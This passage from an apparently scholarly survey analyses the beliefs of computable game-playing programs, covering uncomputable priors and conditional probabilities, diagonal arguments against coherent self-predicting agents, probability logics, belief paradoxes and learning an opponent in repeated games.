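If a program's answers count as its beliefs, those beliefs can leave out some logical consequences of what it has stored, as with 97. Doyle pointed out that they can also include things that don't follow logically, for instance when a program assumes that a typical member of a category has the usual properties. He argued that agents should construct whichever beliefs they expect to be most useful, even if these are not the logical consequences of what they have stored. This looks circular, since judging usefulness already requires probabilities and preferences. Doyle replied that the agent need not actually compare how useful different beliefs would be, as long as it behaves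 as if it had. The designer of a player program can make this comparison beforehand. A rule such as "return 1/2 if the calculation has not finished after a million steps" may be a good choice even though it sometimes gives a poor answer.

Some programs make random choices as they run, so the same query can produce different answers. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, treat the answers of such a program as evidence. Suppose a test always returns "prime" for a prime number, and returns "prime" with probability 1/4 for a number that is not. A player who initially gave the number a probability of 1/2 of being prime should raise that to 0.8 when the test returns "prime".

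### How code fixes a prior

A's built-in prior is the set of answers it would give to every possible query in its initial state, before it receives any evidence. The designer may have written this prior deliberately, as with the two hypotheses about Bob, but A has one even if the designer never thought about it. For example, a program might return 1/2 for any event its designer did not foresee. If three people are running for an office and only one can win, the program will give each of them a probability of 1/2. The total is 3/2, which violates the axioms of probability, though the default may have looked neutral when the designer added it.

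Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, measuring a hypothesis's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, discusses two familiar problems with this prior. It depends on which universal machine runs the programs, and it is not computable. Defenders reply to the first problem that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate, and to the second that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that these replies are in tension. A player program can only use a computable approximation, so its designer faces both problems together. Convergence is also little help in a game played once, because the players have to move before they have any data about each other.

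Computability rules out some priors. In a lottery over all the whole numbers in which every ticket has the same chance, each ticket must have probability zero, yet some ticket is certain to win. Such a lottery is impossible under countable additivity, the axiom that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events sum to the probability that one of them happens. Some theorists prefer a weaker axiom that covers only finite collections of events, which allows the lottery. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* proves that no computable measure satisfies only the weaker axiom on a countably generated space, such as the space of endless sequences of heads and tails. A countably generated space is one that can be built up from a list of basic events. The paper concludes that countable additivity is the appropriate norm for agents with limited powers.

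### Conditioning on evidence

In a program with probabilities, TELL can just add each new piece of evidence to a list, and ASK can compute probabilities from that list. If E is all the evidence on the list, A's probability for an event is A's prior probability for the event and E together, divided by A's prior probability for E. The order in which the evidence arrived makes no difference.

A divides one approximation by another. If both are within δ of the correct values, the quotient is wrong by at most 2δ divided by the estimate of E's probability. Rarer evidence therefore requires more accurate estimates. A particular record of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin has probability 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, so a program would need each estimate to more than 300 decimal places for the quotient to be meaningful. This takes a lot of computation, but A can do it if E has a positive probability. If E has probability zero,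 A will keep computing better estimates forever and never find one that it can safely divide by.

Evidence of probability zero is common in theory. If a player's private cost can be any real number, every exact cost may have probability zero, and the usual definition of conditional probability is used instead of simple division. Ackerman, Freer and Roy showed in *On the computability of conditional probability* (2010) and *Noncomputable Conditional Distributions* (2011) that a computable prior can then have conditional probabilities that no program can compute.

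A small example shows how this can happen. Somebody picks a Turing machine, tells A its number n, and tosses a fair coin that A cannot observe. A then receives an endless string of 0s and 1s. If machine n halts after exactly t steps when started on an empty tape, the t-th digit is 1 if the hidden coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. Separate fair tosses determine the remaining digits, or all the digits if the machine never halts.

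A's prior is easy to compute. To find the probability that the coin landed heads and the string begins with a given sequence of L digits, A runs machine n for L steps. If the machine has not halted by then, the probability is 1/2 to the power L + 1. If it halted at step t, the probability is 1/2 to the power L when the t-th digit is 1, and zero when that digit is 0. After reading L digits, A can therefore calculate its belief in heads exactly, which is 1/2 until the machine halts and 0 or 1 afterwards.

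Given the entire string, however, the probability of heads is 1/2 if the machine never halts, and 0 or 1 if it does. A program that could approximate this probability to within 1/5 would therefore show which machines halt. The string does not help solve the halting problem. The program would have to answer after reading finitely many digits, and its answer would have to be correct for almost every continuation of the string. One could therefore feed it finite strings until it answered, and learn whether machine n halts.

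No player ever reads an endless string, and A's belief after each finite part of it is computable. The theorem is therefore a bigger problem for models whose players learn exact real numbers than for programs that record measurements to a few decimal places. But it does mean that a program can update correctly at every step and still be approaching a belief that no program can compute.

### What one program believes about another

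A and a second program, B, each hold beliefs about the same toss of a fair coin. Each receives a private signal of heads or tails that is right with probability 0.8, and the signals' errors are independent. A's signal is heads. The probability that the coin landed heads and A's signal is right is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability that it landed tails and the signal is wrong is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A therefore believes heads with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

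A also has an implicit belief about B. B's signal will be heads if the coin landed heads and the signal is right, or if the coin landed tails and the signal is wrong. A's probability that B gets a heads signal is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. If B has the same prior, it will assign heads a probability of 0.8 after a heads signal and 0.2 after a tails signal. A therefore expects B's probability of heads to average 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2, or 0.608.

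Now suppose B's built-in prior for heads is 0.2 and A's code contains this fact. After a heads signal, B's weights are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for heads and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for tails, so its belief in heads is 0.5. After a tails signal, the weights are 0.04 and 0.64, so its belief in heads is 1/17. A still assigns probability 0.68 to B having received a heads signal, because this depends on A's own beliefs about the coin and the signals. A now expects B's belief in heads to average 0.68 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 1/17, or about 0.36.

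| | B's prior is 0.5 | B's prior is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **B's belief in heads after a heads signal** | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| **B's belief in heads after a tails signal** | 0.2 | 0.059 |
| **Average that A expects** | 0.608 | 0.359 |

These averages leave out part of what A believes. Suppose somebody offers B an even bet on heads, and B accepts only if its belief is above one half. With the shared prior, A gives probability 0.68 to B accepting. With the other prior, A gives it probability zero, since even a heads signal raises B's belief only to 0.5. The 0.68 cannot be worked out from the average of 0.608 alone, because A would have the same average if it were certain that B believed 0.608, and it would then be certain that B would accept.

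The calculation extends to higher levels. With the shared prior, A expects B to expect A's own belief to average about 0.539. The averages at successive levels are 0.8, 0.608 and 0.539, and each further level multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 0.36, so they approach the prior that both programs share. They behave differently if B's prior is 0.2 and both programs' priors are common knowledge. A then expects B to expect A's belief to average about 0.449, and further levels alternate. Chains that end with A's belief about the coin approach 0.41, while chains that end with B's approach 0.26. (Whether rational players ought to share a prior is another matter.)

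If nobody had told A about B's prior, A might have used its own code to predict B's beliefs and got 0.608, which is too high by about a quarter. Kaplan and Schubert call this method simulative reasoning, and they make it safe by assuming that all agents have functionally identical belief machines and differ only in what they have learned. Three further conditions guarantee correct conclusions. Telling a machine something it already believes must not change its beliefs. For any state, there must be a finite list of sentences that reproduces that state's beliefs when told to a machine in its initial state, without making the machine give up any belief. The order of the sentences in such a list must not matter.

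When the conditions hold, Ann can enter some of Bob's beliefs into a fresh machine and ask it a question. If the machine answers yes, Bob believes the same thing, even though he may have learned much more than Ann entered. This does not work with probabilities, because a simulation based on part of B's evidence can give the wrong answer. One heads signal raises B's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, but a tails signal that A did not know about would return it to 0.5. A therefore has to simulate B for each signal that B may have received and weight the answers, as in the calculation of 0.608.

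A may also be unsure about B's prior. If A gives each of the priors above probability 1/2, whatever the coin shows, it expects an average of about 0.483. The same method works for any finite list of possible priors, and more generally for any list of programs that all answer. It runs into trouble when B could be any program, including one that never answers.

### Beliefs about beliefs that no program can approximate

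B's belief is the output of a program, so A's belief about B's belief is a belief about what that program will output. An idealised player would be certain of the output of every program that halts, since the output follows logically from the program's text and input. No program that always gives an answer can have such beliefs, even approximately.

The proof uses two sets of player programs, Y and Z, that no program can separate. Each player program is run with its own text as evidence, to compute its probability that the coin landed heads. Programs that return 1 are in Y, and programs that return 0 are in Z. Programs that return anything else, or run forever, are in neither set. Y and Z are recursively inseparable, which means that they have no members in common and that no program that always halts can return one answer for everything in Y and another for everything in Z, whichever answer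 it returns for programs outside both sets.

Suppose A answers every query and is certain of the output of every program that halts. It must then give probability 1 to the event "this program returns 1 on its own text" for every program in Y, and probability 0 for every program in Z. It may give any probability at all to the others. Using A, one can write a program S that does the following:

1. It takes the text of a program.
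2. It asks A for the probability that this program returns 1 on its own text, to within 1/4.
3. It returns 0 if A's answer is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

Because A always answers, S always halts. For a program in Y, A's answer is at least 3/4 and S returns 0. For a program in Z, A's answer is at most 1/4 and S returns 1. S therefore separates Y from Z.

If S returns 1 when run on its own text, it belongs to Y, so A's answer was at least 3/4 and S should have returned 0. If S returns 0, it belongs to Z, so A's answer was at most 1/4 and S should have returned 1. Both cases are contradictory, so A cannot exist.

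Allowing A a larger error would not help, because the proof works for any permitted error below 1/2. If an error of 1/2 were allowed, a program could answer 1/2 to every query, which would give no information. The proof also does not require A to recognise which programs halt, since A may give any answer about those that do not. In this respect the result is stronger than an appeal to the halting problem.

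S resembles D, the program that defeated R in matching pennies. R had to name a move, whereas A returns a probability and could stay undecided about S. A fails because it is assumed to be certain of the output of every program that halts. Full coherence would guarantee this certainty, so a program that must always answer cannot be fully coherent.

Without the assumption, A can exist, but it will be badly unsure of some simple facts. Suppose S requests A's probability that S returns 1, to within 1/n instead of 1/4. If A's answer is above 1/2, S returns 0, an output to which A assigned a probability below 1/2 + 1/n. If the answer is 1/2 or less, S returns 1, to which A assigned a probability of at most 1/2 + 1/n. In both cases, S's output is the result of a finite calculation that A could have completed if it had not been required to answer first.

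*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and keeps refining these probabilities as it runs. They include statements about the outputs of long calculations and about the algorithm's own probabilities.

One could instead keep the certainty and allow A to leave some queries unanswered. A would then run each program and return 1 or 0 when the program did, so every answer it gave would be correct. When S queried A about S, A would run S, which would make the same query again, and so on forever. S would belong to neither set, and the contradiction would disappear. But A would have no belief about S and no general way to detect that a program would never halt. A could return a provisional 1/2 and correct it if the program halted, but its beliefs would then be only limit-computable.

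The difficulty also disappears if every program that A might face is certain to answer, as in Tennenholtz's loop-free language. A can run any such program to the end and be certain of the result. S is not one of these programs, because A itself cannot be written in that language. If it could be, adding the third step of S would produce another program in the language, and the contradiction would return.

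A can therefore be certain about every program in a language only if A is outside that language, and B cannot have the same advantage over A at the same time. Suppose A can predict every program in a language that includes B, and B can predict every program in a language that includes A. If the language A predicts allows even minor changes to its programs, somebody could alter B so that it finds A's prediction about any given program and reverses it. The altered program would still belong to that language, and A would be wrong about it.

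## Events a program can describe, 1988 to 2026

A player program receives every query as a finite text, so it can have beliefs only about describable events, which are those with a finite description that the program can take as input. In a small model, this restriction excludes no events. Ann's table of Bob's types and moves has four cells, so it contains only 2⁴ = 16 events, and a program can store a name for each. But if Ann and Bob play forever, almost every event lacks a description.

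### More events than descriptions

A description is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Sorting the strings by length, and alphabetically within each length, puts them all in one list. The events they describe therefore also form a list, E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on.

The list always omits some event. For each whole number n, let sₙ be the sequence in which Bob shows tails in round n and heads in every other round. Let X be the event that Bob's moves form a sequence sₙ that is not in the listed event Eₙ. X contains sₙ exactly when Eₙ does not, so X differs from every event on the list. Adding X to the list would not help, because the same construction would produce another missing event.

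The rule for building X takes only a sentence, but the language of the list cannot express it, because the rule refers to what the descriptions on the list mean. If the language could express the rule, X would be Eₘ for some number m, and sₘ would belong to X exactly when it did not belong to X. A richer language can describe X, but it has its own list of descriptions, which omits other events.

### Probabilities for endless play

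A computable prior about Bob's endless play needs a probability only for each finite string of opening moves. The probabilities of other events follow by taking limits. Suppose A again gives probability 1/2 to Bob always showing heads and 1/2 to his tossing a fair coin. The probability that he ever shows tails is the sum of the probabilities that his first tails comes in round one, round two and so on, which is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2.

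Calculating the probability that Bob shows tails infinitely often takes two limits. The probability that he shows no tails from round n + 1 to a later round m is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2ᵐ⁻ⁿ. As m grows, this falls to 1/2, which is the probability of no tails at all after round n. That probability is 1/2 for every n, so its limit as n grows is also 1/2, and this limit is the probability that Bob shows only finitely many tails. The probability that he shows infinitely many is therefore 1/2.

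A can work out these limits because its prior has a simple formula, but a simple prior is not always enough. In the earlier example, a fair coin first shows tails in a round k for which machine k halts. A program can produce approximations that converge to the probability of that event, but it can't compute how close each approximation is. If machine k must instead halt on every possible input, the k-th binary digit of the event's probability is 1 when machine k does so and 0 when it doesn't. Running the machine can't confirm that it halts on every input, because there is always another input to try, and can't refute it, because an unfinished run may still finish. No program can produce approximations that converge to this probability, so it is not even limit-computable.

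Some priors are also not computable. If Ann is certain that Bob will follow one particular endless sequence, her prior is computable exactly when a program can print that sequence. If she thinks he is tossing a biased coin, her prior is computable exactly when the bias is a computable number, as Belot notes.

The designer of a player program therefore has to choose a language for its queries. If the language covers only events whose outcome is known after a stated number of rounds, A can answer every query by adding up the probabilities of finitely many strings, but nobody can ask it whether Bob will ever show tails. If the language covers every event that English can describe, A will be unable to answer some queries correctly.

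### Probability outside every list

Madan and Owings (1988), in *Decision theory with complex uncertainties*, argue that the probabilities of all the possibilities a player lists should add up to less than one. They construct a probability measure on the set of all codes for computable functions, in which no "effectively accountable" set of codes has a probability above some number β less than one. They also show that such measures are consistent with the axioms for rational preference from which Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities in 1954.

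To apply this to a game, let each code be a program Bob might use that takes a round number and always returns heads or tails. On the natural reading, a set of codes is accountable if some program can list its members. No program can list all the codes without also listing some programs that fail to return a move. If a program lists only programs that always return a move, Bob can use a program that, in round n, runs the n-th program on the list for that round and makes the opposite move. Bob's program always returns a move, but it is not on the list because it differs from the n-th program in round n.

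This alone doesn't show that the missing codes have much probability, because under an ordinary, countably additive measure they could have as little as one likes. The set of codes is infinite, but its members can be numbered, though not by a program. Under such a measure, the total probability of the first n codes would therefore climb towards one as n grows and eventually pass β. But a program can list any finite set of codes, so Madan and Owings' measure must be merely finitely additive, like the lottery in which every whole number has the same chance.

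A sketch shows how such a measure is possible. Two lists of codes can be merged into a single list, which still omits some codes. It is therefore consistent to give every listable set probability zero and the set of all codes probability one, much as the lottery gives probability zero to every finite set of tickets. Averaging this measure with an ordinary one, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, gives a measure in which no listable set has a probability above 0.9. (Satisfying Savage's axioms takes more work, because they require every single code to have probability zero.)

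Suppose Ann has such a prior with β = 0.9, and her list accounts for the full 0.9. The listed programs that show heads in the first round have a total probability of 0.48, and those that show tails have 0.42. Ann can't determine the better move from her list alone, because the unlisted programs have the remaining probability of 0.1. If she scales the listed probabilities up to sum to one, heads has a probability of about 0.53 and she should show heads. But if the unlisted programs all show tails, heads has a probability of only 0.48 and she should show tails.

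The result shows that such a prior satisfies Savage's axioms, but it does not show that a rational player must have one, because other measures that satisfy the axioms put all their probability on one listable set. The argument is better as a warning about decision analyses that scale the probabilities of the listed possibilities to sum to one, which assumes that the list is complete.

### Languages for probabilities and beliefs

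To reason about probabilities, a program needs a way to write statements about the probabilities of events as well as a way to describe the events. Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo gave a formal language for such statements in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, which appeared at a conference in 1988 and in full in 1990.

The language starts with symbols for simple facts, such as h for "Bob shows heads" and f for "Bob is of the first type", and combines them with "and", "or" and "not". The expression w(h) stands for the probability of h. A basic formula multiplies such probabilities by whole numbers, adds the results and states that the sum is at least some number. Basic formulas can in turn be combined with "and", "or" and "not". One example is

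4w(f and h) − 3w(f) ≥ 0.

If f has positive probability, the formula means that the probability of heads, given that Bob is of the first type, is at least 3/4. In Ann's table, f has probability 0.5, and so do f and h together, so the left side is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the formula is true. The language can express a condition on a conditional probability even though it has no division.

One can use the language to check whether a program's answers are coherent. The program in an earlier example gave each of three candidates a probability of 1/2 of winning an office that only one can win. Let a, b and c stand for their victories. Then w(a) = w(b) = w(c) = 1/2, and every pair of victories has probability zero. These answers are coherent only if the eight combinations of true and false for a, b and c can be assigned nonnegative probabilities that satisfy these equations and sum to one. This is impossible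 because the probabilities would have to sum to at least 3/2.

Deciding whether some probabilities satisfy a formula is NP-complete, the same class as deciding whether an ordinary formula with no probabilities can be true. Halpern and Pucella (2002) describe this as somewhat surprising, since n symbols have 2ⁿ combinations. The result relies on a fact about linear equations. If a system of k equations has a solution with no negative numbers, it has one in which at most k of the numbers are above zero. Such a solution is short enough to write down and check quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly.

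Fagin and colleagues also cover events to which a measure assigns no probability. Suppose A gives probability 1/2 to Bob being of the first type, knows that this type always shows heads, and has no probabilities for what the second type does. A's degree of support is then 1/2 for heads and zero for tails. This case corresponds to Dempster–Shafer theory, a theory of evidence in which degrees of belief in an event and its opposite may sum to less than one.

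Games also require statements about what one player believes about another's beliefs. *The Modal Logic of Probability* (Heifetz and Mongin, 1998) uses a simpler basic statement, that an event has a probability of at least some fraction. The event may itself be a statement of this kind, as in "Ann gives probability at least 0.5 to Bob's being certain that she will show heads", which is true in Ann's table. The paper's models are Harsanyi's type spaces, in which each state of the world fixes the facts of the game and a probability measure for each player. Every statement is finite and reaches only finitely many levels of the belief hierarchy, but the number of levels has no upper limit.

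Robert Aumann had proposed axioms for this language in 1995. Heifetz and Mongin show that the axioms are all valid but do not imply every valid principle. For example, they do not imply that if two mutually exclusive events have probabilities of at most 0.3 and 0.4, the probability that one of them happens is at most 0.7. Heifetz and Mongin's replacement compares two lists of events. If every outcome belongs to the same number of events on each list, the probabilities on the two lists must have the same total. The lists "A, B" and "A or B, A and B" meet this condition. If A has probability at least 0.6 and B at least 0.7, both totals are at least 1.3. The probability of "A or B" is at most 1, so the probability of "A and B" must be at least 0.3.

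The need for such an elaborate axiom also bears on programs that only say which of two events is more likely. Bruno de Finetti had listed some natural conditions on such comparisons and asked whether they guaranteed that some probabilities would fit. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that they do not. Suppose a program makes these comparisons about which horse will win a race between five:

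| Less likely winner | More likely winner |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 or 3 |
| 2 or 3 | 1 or 4 |
| 1 or 5 | 3 or 4 |
| 1, 3 or 4 | 2 or 5 |

These comparisons can be part of an ordering that meets all of de Finetti's conditions. But horses 1, 3 and 4 appear twice in each column, and horses 2 and 5 appear once in each, so any probabilities would give the columns the same total, even though each event on the right is supposed to be more likely than the one on its left.

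With the new axiom, Heifetz and Mongin's system can prove every statement that is true in all their models, and an algorithm can decide which statements those are. However, the system cannot prove everything that follows from an infinite set of statements. For example, the statements that an event's probability is below one half, at least 0.4, at least 0.49, at least 0.499 and so on cannot all be true, because no real number satisfies them all. But any finite number of them can be true together, and a proof uses only finitely many statements, so no proof can derive a contradiction from them.

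### A belief that no player can hold

The problems so far involve events that have no description or whose probabilities no program can compute. In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, Brandenburger and Keisler (2006) found a different problem, which affects idealised players as well as programs. The problem starts from the sentence "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong."

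A player's assumption is the strongest thing the player believes, and all of the player's other beliefs follow from it. If Bob thinks Ann may be in any of three states and rules out all others, his assumption is that she is in one of those three. He also believes anything weaker, such as that she is in one of those three states or a fourth.

Suppose the sentence is true. If Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, then the assumption she attributes to him is true, so in her view his assumption is right. If she doesn't believe that his assumption is wrong, then the assumption she attributes to him is false, so in her view it is wrong, which means she does believe it is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

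The formal version drops the words "right" and "wrong". Each player has a set of possible states, and in each state the player considers at least one of the other player's states possible. Each player must also have at least one state in which they rule out one of the other player's states. Let D be the set of Ann's states in which she considers possible only those states of Bob in which he rules out the state she is in. Being in D is the formal counterpart of Ann believing that Bob's assumption is wrong. Now suppose that in some state x, Ann believes that Bob assumes D. Then in every state of Bob that Ann considers possible in x, Bob must consider possible all the members of D and no other states.

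Suppose Ann has a state x in which she believes that Bob assumes D. If x is in D, then in any state of Bob that she considers possible, Bob considers x possible because he assumes D, but he also rules x out because x is in D. If x is not in D, then Ann considers possible some state in which Bob does not rule x out. In that state Bob considers only members of D possible, so x is in D. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Ann has no state in which she believes that Bob assumes D.

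If Bob has a state that assumes D, the statement "Bob assumes D" is true in that state, but Ann can never believe it. If D has members and none of Bob's states assumes it, then D can be true of Ann, but Bob can never assume it. Brandenburger and Keisler call such a gap a hole. They prove that every model of this kind has a hole describable in first-order logic, using only "and", "or", "not", "for all", "there exists" and the relations in the model. A hole must occur at one of six fairly simple statements. The first is a tautology, and the second is that Bob rules out nothing.

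Some holes follow from counting alone. If Bob has n states, Ann needs 2ⁿ − 1 states to be able to assume every non-empty set of them, and Bob needs correspondingly many to do the same for hers, so both conditions cannot hold. But a language with finitely many symbols can describe only countably many sets, and an infinite model has enough states to assume them all. Brandenburger and Keisler construct models without holes for languages that cannot mention the players' beliefs about each other, and the paradox arises when a language can mention those beliefs.

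They also show several ways to avoid it. Suitable models exist if players need only be able to believe each statement, not assume it, or if only one player must be able to assume every statement about the other. The most useful remedy is to remove "not" from the language but keep the belief and assumption operators, so that the language can no longer express D. This matters to game theorists because two derivations of backward induction from conditions on how players reason use models without holes, and both in effect restrict the language.

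Brandenburger and Keisler interpret their theorem to mean that players with the same tools as the theorist who analyses them can think about some statements that they cannot assume. The theorem does not rule out a player program that takes "Bob assumes D" as a query and returns 1/2, because in its models a player either has a belief or lacks it. But being able to read a description does not guarantee that a program could ever be certain that the description is true.

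### States as complete descriptions

Suppose each state is a maximally specific description of the world, including everything each player knows and does not know, and each player can reason exactly as well as some computing machine. Most such descriptions are infinite, so no program could read them in full, though it could still answer questions about particular statements. But it can know only a limited amount about its own ignorance.

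Suppose Ann is a machine that runs all other machines in parallel, each on an empty tape, and learns that machine k halts when it does. If knowledge must be true, she knows that a machine halts if and only if it does halt. Suppose also that whenever she does not know something, she knows that she does not know it. Then for any k, she will eventually produce either "machine k halts" or "I do not know that machine k halts". Waiting to see which one appears would solve the halting problem, which no machine can do. So there must be something Ann does not know without knowing that she does not know it.

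The usual model of knowledge in game theory divides the states into separate groups, and a player knows which group contains the true state. A player who does not know something therefore always knows that she does not. A theorist who describes Ann's knowledge fully and takes her to be a machine needs a different model, because Ann may then not know something and also not know that she does not know it.

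### Must a program's beliefs be countably additive?

The axioms of probability may also look different when the player is a program. In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) argue that computable probability theory is a fitting way to model the beliefs of reasoners with limited computing power. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (posted in 2024 and published in *Philosophy of Science* in 2026), Josiah Lopez-Wild uses the theory to argue for countable additivity.

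The theorem in the 2024 version concerns an algebra of events, a collection that contains the complement of each of its events and the union of any two. The algebra must be countably generated, but it need not contain the unions of infinite sequences of events. The program reads an endless list of facts about an event rather than a finite description of it. Each fact is that the event strictly includes some simpler event or is strictly included in one, and every such fact must appear somewhere on the list. If the outcomes are whole numbers, the simpler events are the finite sets and the sets that omit only finitely many numbers. The program must return better and better approximations to the event's probability and can't retract any of them. By the theorem, no program can do this for a merely finitely additive measure.

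The argument works because a program must give each approximation after reading only part of the list. In the lottery over the whole numbers, every finite set has probability zero and every set that omits only finitely many numbers has probability one. A list for the set of all whole numbers might begin with the facts that the event includes 1, that it includes 2, and so on. At some point the program must output a probability near one. But the entries it has read by then could also begin a list for a finite set, which has probability zero.

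This argument has a gap. The list for the set of all whole numbers must also contain the fact that the event includes every number except 1. This is false of any finite set, and a program can wait for a fact of this kind. The algebra of finite sets and sets that omit finitely many numbers gives a counterexample to the theorem. It is countably generated, and the lottery on it is finitely but not countably additive. The list for each event eventually contains either the fact that the event includes a set omitting only finitely many numbers or the fact that some finite set includes the event, but never both. A program that returns one in the first case and zero in the second therefore computes the lottery exactly. The proof wrongly assumes that a growing sequence of events always converges to its union in the paper's topology.

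In the query model the lottery is even easier to compute, because each of these events has a finite description, such as "3, 5 and 8" or "everything except 3, 5 and 8". The program returns zero if the description lists the numbers included and one if it lists the numbers excluded. So a program can have coherent beliefs that are not countably additive, at least if its language can describe only these events.

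The result becomes true in a richer language. Let queries describe a set of whole numbers by giving any program that takes a number and always returns "in" or "out". Suppose a player program A can compute the lottery for all such sets. One can then write a program that decides whether a number n is in a set by doing the following:

1. It writes out its own code, which describes the set.
2. It asks A for the probability of that set, to within 1/4, and runs A for n steps.
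3. If A has returned an answer above 1/2 by then, it returns "out". Otherwise it returns "in".

This program always returns an answer, so A must be able to give its set a probability. If A returns more than 1/2, every number past some point is out of the set, so the set is finite and its probability is zero. If A returns 1/2 or less, every number is in the set and its probability is one. Either way, A is wrong by at least 1/2. If A never answers, it has failed to compute a probability. A countably additive measure does not have this problem. If each number n has probability 1/2ⁿ, A can check the first ten numbers and be within 1/1,000 of the right answer, whichever later numbers are in the set.

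The same construction works for every merely finitely additive measure on the whole numbers, given a suitable threshold and accuracy. A coherent program that can answer queries about every set of this kind must therefore have countably additive beliefs. So whether Lopez-Wild's conclusion holds depends on which events the program can describe.

His step from what programs can do to what they ought to do relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". If bounded agents should be coherent, and can be coherent only by being countably additive, then they should be countably additive. De Finetti, who defended the lottery, would have to give up little if this were right, because he objected to treating countable additivity as a requirement of rationality but did not say that anyone was required to violate it. The principle also casts doubt on the premise that bounded agents should be coherent.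 Full coherence would require a program to be certain of the output of every program that halts. A program that must answer every query cannot do this, so if "ought" implies "can", it is not required to be fully coherent.

For an infinite sequence of coin tosses, the choice between finite and countable additivity often makes no difference. Any finitely additive assignment of probabilities to the basic events extends to exactly one countably additive measure. Belot uses a fact of this kind to show that a computable player could not learn more sequences by using priors that are only finitely additive. If A is asked only about finite strings of moves, its answers cannot show whether its probabilities are countably additive or only finitely additive.

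Madan and Owings' measure, by contrast, gives every finite set of codes a probability of at most β and the set of all codes a probability of one. The program above would make any attempt to compute this measure fail, given a threshold between β and one and a sufficiently accurate query. A player program can reserve a probability of 0.1 for opponents it has not listed, but it cannot distribute that 0.1 among them as Madan and Owings' measure does and still answer queries about every set that a program can decide.

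## Learning an opponent from a built-in prior, 1993 to 2005

A program that plays the same opponent repeatedly can condition on the opponent's moves, whereas a program that plays only once has to rely on its built-in prior. Whether the evidence from repeated play makes up for a poor prior depends on which opponents the prior leaves out.

### Three possible opponents

Suppose A plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Howard's payoffs, and values later rounds almost as much as the present one. Its prior gives probability 0.6 to Bob using tit-for-tat, 0.2 to Bob always defecting, and 0.2 to Bob tossing a fair coin each round. A and Bob both cooperate in the first round. To update, A multiplies each program's probability by the chance that the program would have cooperated, which gives 0.6, 0 and 0.1, and divides each result by their sum.

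| | Tit-for-tat | Always defects | Tosses a coin | Bob cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before play** | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| **After he cooperates once** | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| **After he cooperates twice** | 0.92 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.96 |

The last column assumes that A keeps cooperating. If the list had also contained a program that always cooperates, A could not have distinguished it from tit-for-tat without defecting, but A would still have predicted Bob's moves correctly.

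Now suppose Bob uses a program that isn't on the list. It defects in the first round and then copies A's previous move, so it differs from tit-for-tat only in its first move. Bob's first defection rules out tit-for-tat and leaves probabilities of 2/3 for constant defection and 1/3 for the coin. Neither of those programs responds to what A does, so A defects from then on. In the second round Bob cooperates, because A cooperated in the first. This rules out constant defection and leaves A certain that Bob is tossing a coin.

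From the third round on, Bob defects every time because A does, yet A still assigns probability 1/2 to Bob cooperating. Even a thousand defections in a row will not change this, because A has no other program to switch to. A earns 1 per round when it could earn 2 by cooperating. Without the coin on the list, A would be even worse off, because Bob's second move would have had probability zero and A could not have updated its beliefs.

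### What a grain of truth guarantees

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) gave a condition under which such errors die out. In their model, the players repeat a game forever, discount later payoffs, know their own payoffs and best respond to their beliefs. A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. If every player's prior contains a grain of truth, then with probability one the players learn to predict each other, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

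When Bob's program makes definite moves, A's predictions converge because each move that A was unsure of raises the probability A gives to that program. A's prior might give the program a probability of 0.001. After each move, A divides the program's probability by the probability A had given to the move. If A had given the move 0.9 or less, the program's probability rises by at least a ninth. Since it can never exceed one, this can happen at most 65 times, however long the game lasts, but those rounds can come at any point. If Bob's program randomises, A learns the probabilities of its moves but can't predict its coin tosses, and a similar argument limits the total error that A can expect to make.

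Once forecasts are nearly right, each player is best responding to roughly what the other will do, as in a Nash equilibrium. Beliefs about situations that never arise may still be wrong. For example, Ann and Bob might both defect forever, each wrongly certain that the other would never reward cooperation. Their strategies need not form an equilibrium, but they make the same moves as in an equilibrium where both always defect. Kalai and Lehrer show that one can always get an equilibrium with nearly the same play by changing the strategies to fit the players' beliefs about positions they never reach.

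Sandroni and Werlang show in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that the same condition does not guarantee approximate equilibrium play when the game is long but finite. To see how play can differ from exact equilibrium play, suppose Ann and Bob both use tit-for-tat until the last round and then defect. Each gives the other's actual strategy a probability of 0.1 and pure tit-for-tat 0.9. Over the last two rounds, a player would earn 4 by defecting one round early and expects 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8 by waiting. Both priors contain a grain of truth, both players best respond, and every forecast before the last round is good. Yet they cooperate until the last round, while in any Nash equilibrium of this game they would defect throughout.

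A defender can also relax the grain of truth assumption. The full theorem still holds if a player gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the actual strategies. Weaker conditions still allow accurate forecasts of the next few rounds, but not of the whole endless future. Even these conditions exclude some opponents, and a designer who doesn't know the opponent cannot check whether they hold.

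### A sequence that defeats any computable prior

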